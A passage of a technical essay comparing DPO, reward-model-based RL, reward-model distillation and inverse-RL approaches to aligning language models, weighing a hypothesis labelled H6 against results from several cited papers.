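In one test set, the wrong programs passed 70 to 90 per cent of the tests, which made the correct program hard to spot. At 14 billion parameters, long reasoning raised GRPO's score on this set from 44.2 to 66.8 per cent. DPO with long reasoning scored 67.6 per cent, so online training added nothing on the set where long reasoning mattered most.

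The task is an unusual case for H6 because the policy's answer is itself a judgement. Deciding whether "candidate C" is the right verdict is about as hard as reaching that verdict. A reward model given only the text should therefore have little advantage, but the checker already has the correct answer.

### What a narrowing gap would mean

If the gap narrowed with model size when the reward model and the policy learned from the same pairs, Shi and colleagues' account would explain this most directly. A larger policy network might be able to represent the best policy when a smaller one could not.

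H6 attributes the gap to a shortage of preference pairs, so it seems to predict a constant gap when a larger network is trained on the same pairs, though it could also be consistent with a narrowing one. A larger model has usually learned more in pre-training, so the correction it has to learn may be simpler. Its extra layers also give it more capacity to compute how each token affects the final reward. Either difference could let direct fitting succeed with fewer pairs.

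Varying the number of pairs at each model size would help separate the two accounts. If a small policy network cannot represent the right policy, more pairs will not close its gap, whereas under H6 they eventually should. The *Aletheia* experiments can't settle this because they use one training set throughout. On summarisation, the gap was about the same at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to support either account.

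### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The puzzle does arise when a reward and a policy learn from the same demonstrations. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It then trained a reward model to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, and used that reward model to improve on the fine-tuned model in helpful and harmless dialogue. A reward model trained on the simpler comparison, between the demonstrations and the model's answers, can separate the two by superficial differences in how they are written.

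The mathematics suggests a reason for the improvement that has nothing to do with simple rewards. With unlimited samples, the best reward for telling the two models' answers apart is

r(x, y) = log( π_SFT(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π_SFT the model after it. If RL then starts from π₀ with a KL penalty, the soft-optimal policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · ( π_SFT(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )^(1/β)

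With β = 1 this is π_SFT, so the extra steps change nothing. With a smaller β, the policy moves further in the direction that fine-tuning took. Suppose fine-tuning raised the odds of summary A against summary B from 1 : 4 to 1 : 1. With β = 0.5, RL raises them to 4 : 1. This helps if fine-tuning moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. One could test that explanation by combining the two models' probabilities directly, without a reward model.

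In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) used no separate reward model. They treated the language model's logits as soft Q-values and added a term to the supervised loss that links the values of successive tokens. They report a better balance between task performance and answer variety than supervised fine-tuning achieves. The policy network carries the reward implicitly, as in DPO, so this improvement cannot come from restricting the search to simple explicit rewards.

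In a newer robotics comparison, Li and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open closed objects whose appearance does not show how they open. The robot failed if the object was less than 90 per cent open after 30 steps. A generator that used the history of earlier attempts failed 20 per cent of the time. When a simpler generator proposed several actions and a verifier used the history to choose among them, the failure rate was 2 per cent.

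H6 predicts a large benefit on multi-step tasks like this one, but the verifier had more information to learn from. It was trained on good and bad actions scored by the simulator, whereas the generator learned to imitate actions that worked. The verifier also chose actions at run time rather than training the policy, so the result resembles best-of-N more than RL.

A verifier can also help without being easier to learn than the generator. Li and colleagues consider a generator that picks a good action 90 per cent of the time and a verifier that judges actions correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Using the verifier to choose between two proposals raises the success rate to 97 per cent. By the same formula, a verifier that is right only 60 per cent of the time still raises the success rate from 90 to about 92 per cent.

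### Agents that act over many steps

An agent may need many searches or other actions for each new attempt, so generating fresh answers takes a lot of resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore trains a research agent with DPO, without online interaction during that stage. A fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and each of the two highest-scoring attempts is paired with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, giving four preference pairs. About 21,000 pairs remain after those with equal scores are removed.

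The scores exist before the pairs, so they cannot come from a reward model trained on those pairs. The attempts also come from the policy's own starting point, as in the online runs of the summarisation experiments. A strong result from this design would show that an agent can manage without repeated rounds of sampling, but it would leave open whether direct fitting needs a scorer.

A test of H6 on agents would instead give both routes only people's choices between whole attempts. If an early search determines whether the final report is good, the policy has to learn the value of that search, while the reward model only has to judge the report. The advantage of learning a reward first should then grow with the number of steps between the search and the report.

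### Distilling a reward model without new answers

Learning a reward and then running reinforcement learning replaces the raters' labels with a reward model's scores and trains the policy on new answers. Reward-model distillation makes only the first change, because it trains the policy on a reward model's scores for existing answers. It should therefore recover most of the two-stage method's advantage if the reward model helps mainly by correcting noisy labels, but little if the reward model helps mainly by scoring answers that raters never saw.

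Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a reward model on the preference pairs and then reuse the same pairs to minimise

( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − β log[ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] + β log[ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )²

For the flatmate pair, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 and β = 1, the loss reaches zero when the policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4.5. DPO, given a single label, would keep raising those odds. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss is also the one RL is meant to find. A limited set of pairs provides no scores for other answers, so under H6 distillation should capture only part of the reward model's benefit.

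In their main experiment, a reward model trained on the Reddit summaries acted as the rater and relabelled all the pairs. It preferred the longer summary in 61 per cent of cases where the lengths clearly differed. The researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The new reward models and the policies all started from the same small PaLM 2 model, and each reward model learned from the same pairs as its policy.

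Distillation clearly beat DPO when the longer summary was preferred at most 50 per cent of the time or more than 60 per cent of the time. The paper reports no significant advantage at 60 per cent, the setting closest to the rate at which the rater naturally preferred longer summaries. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, with no added bias, the distilled policy and the DPO policy each won 48.2 per cent of their direct comparisons and tied the rest.

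Replacing the labels on recorded answers barely helped with ordinary data but helped a good deal with biased data. Simplicity does not explain the gain with biased data well, because "prefer the shorter summary" is about as simple as a reward can be, and a learner that favours simple rewards should be especially prone to adopting it. The finite targets in the distillation loss may have mattered more, since they stop the policy from following any pattern in the labels to an extreme.

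Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They first repeated the central comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters as policies. The explicit reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. Three rounds of online DPO beat offline DPO at both policy sizes. The explicit model also ranked newly written answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one, even though both used the same learning rate, which was not the case in the summarisation experiments.

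Their own method trains the policy on a mixture of the original labels and the reward model's predicted probabilities, without new answers. They report that it performs about as well as online DPO run over several rounds, with about 42 per cent less training time. Taken alone, this would mean that better labels account for most of the advantage of online training.

Part of the benefit is that a reward model's predictions can be more accurate than single labels. If raters prefer A to B 82 per cent of the time, a single label records that probability as either one or zero, with an average squared error of about 0.15. A reward model that predicts 70 per cent has a squared error of only 0.014, because it combines evidence from many similar pairs, much as the fitted straight line combined ten readings. But the DPO policy also predicts a probability for each pair, so this argument doesn't require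 the teacher to be an explicit reward model. Distilling from the DPO policy's probabilities instead would show whether an explicit reward model adds anything.

The choice of teacher may explain the conflict with the tie on the Helpfulness data. Fisch and colleagues used the same base model for teacher and policy. The full method of Zhang and colleagues takes the teacher from a separate "helper class" of language models, which may contain information that the policy's base model lacks. If so, the two routes no longer start with the same information.

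Other experiments keep direct fitting and change only which model writes the answers. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a 7B Mistral model learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own, but instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models did better with their own answers. The benefit of training on a policy's own answers therefore varies, although the stronger model's answers also contain knowledge that the weaker policy lacks.

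Comparing the Helpfulness result with Lin and colleagues' AlpacaEval experiment gives the clearest sign of what the reward model contributes. In the Helpfulness result, an explicit reward model's scores on recorded answers did no better than the original labels. In the AlpacaEval experiment, an explicit reward model's rankings of new answers from a DPO policy raised the win rate more than the policy's own implicit rankings did. The models and datasets differ, but both results are consistent with the reward model being useful mainly for answers no rater has labelled. Both H6 and the account based on surface wording predict this pattern.
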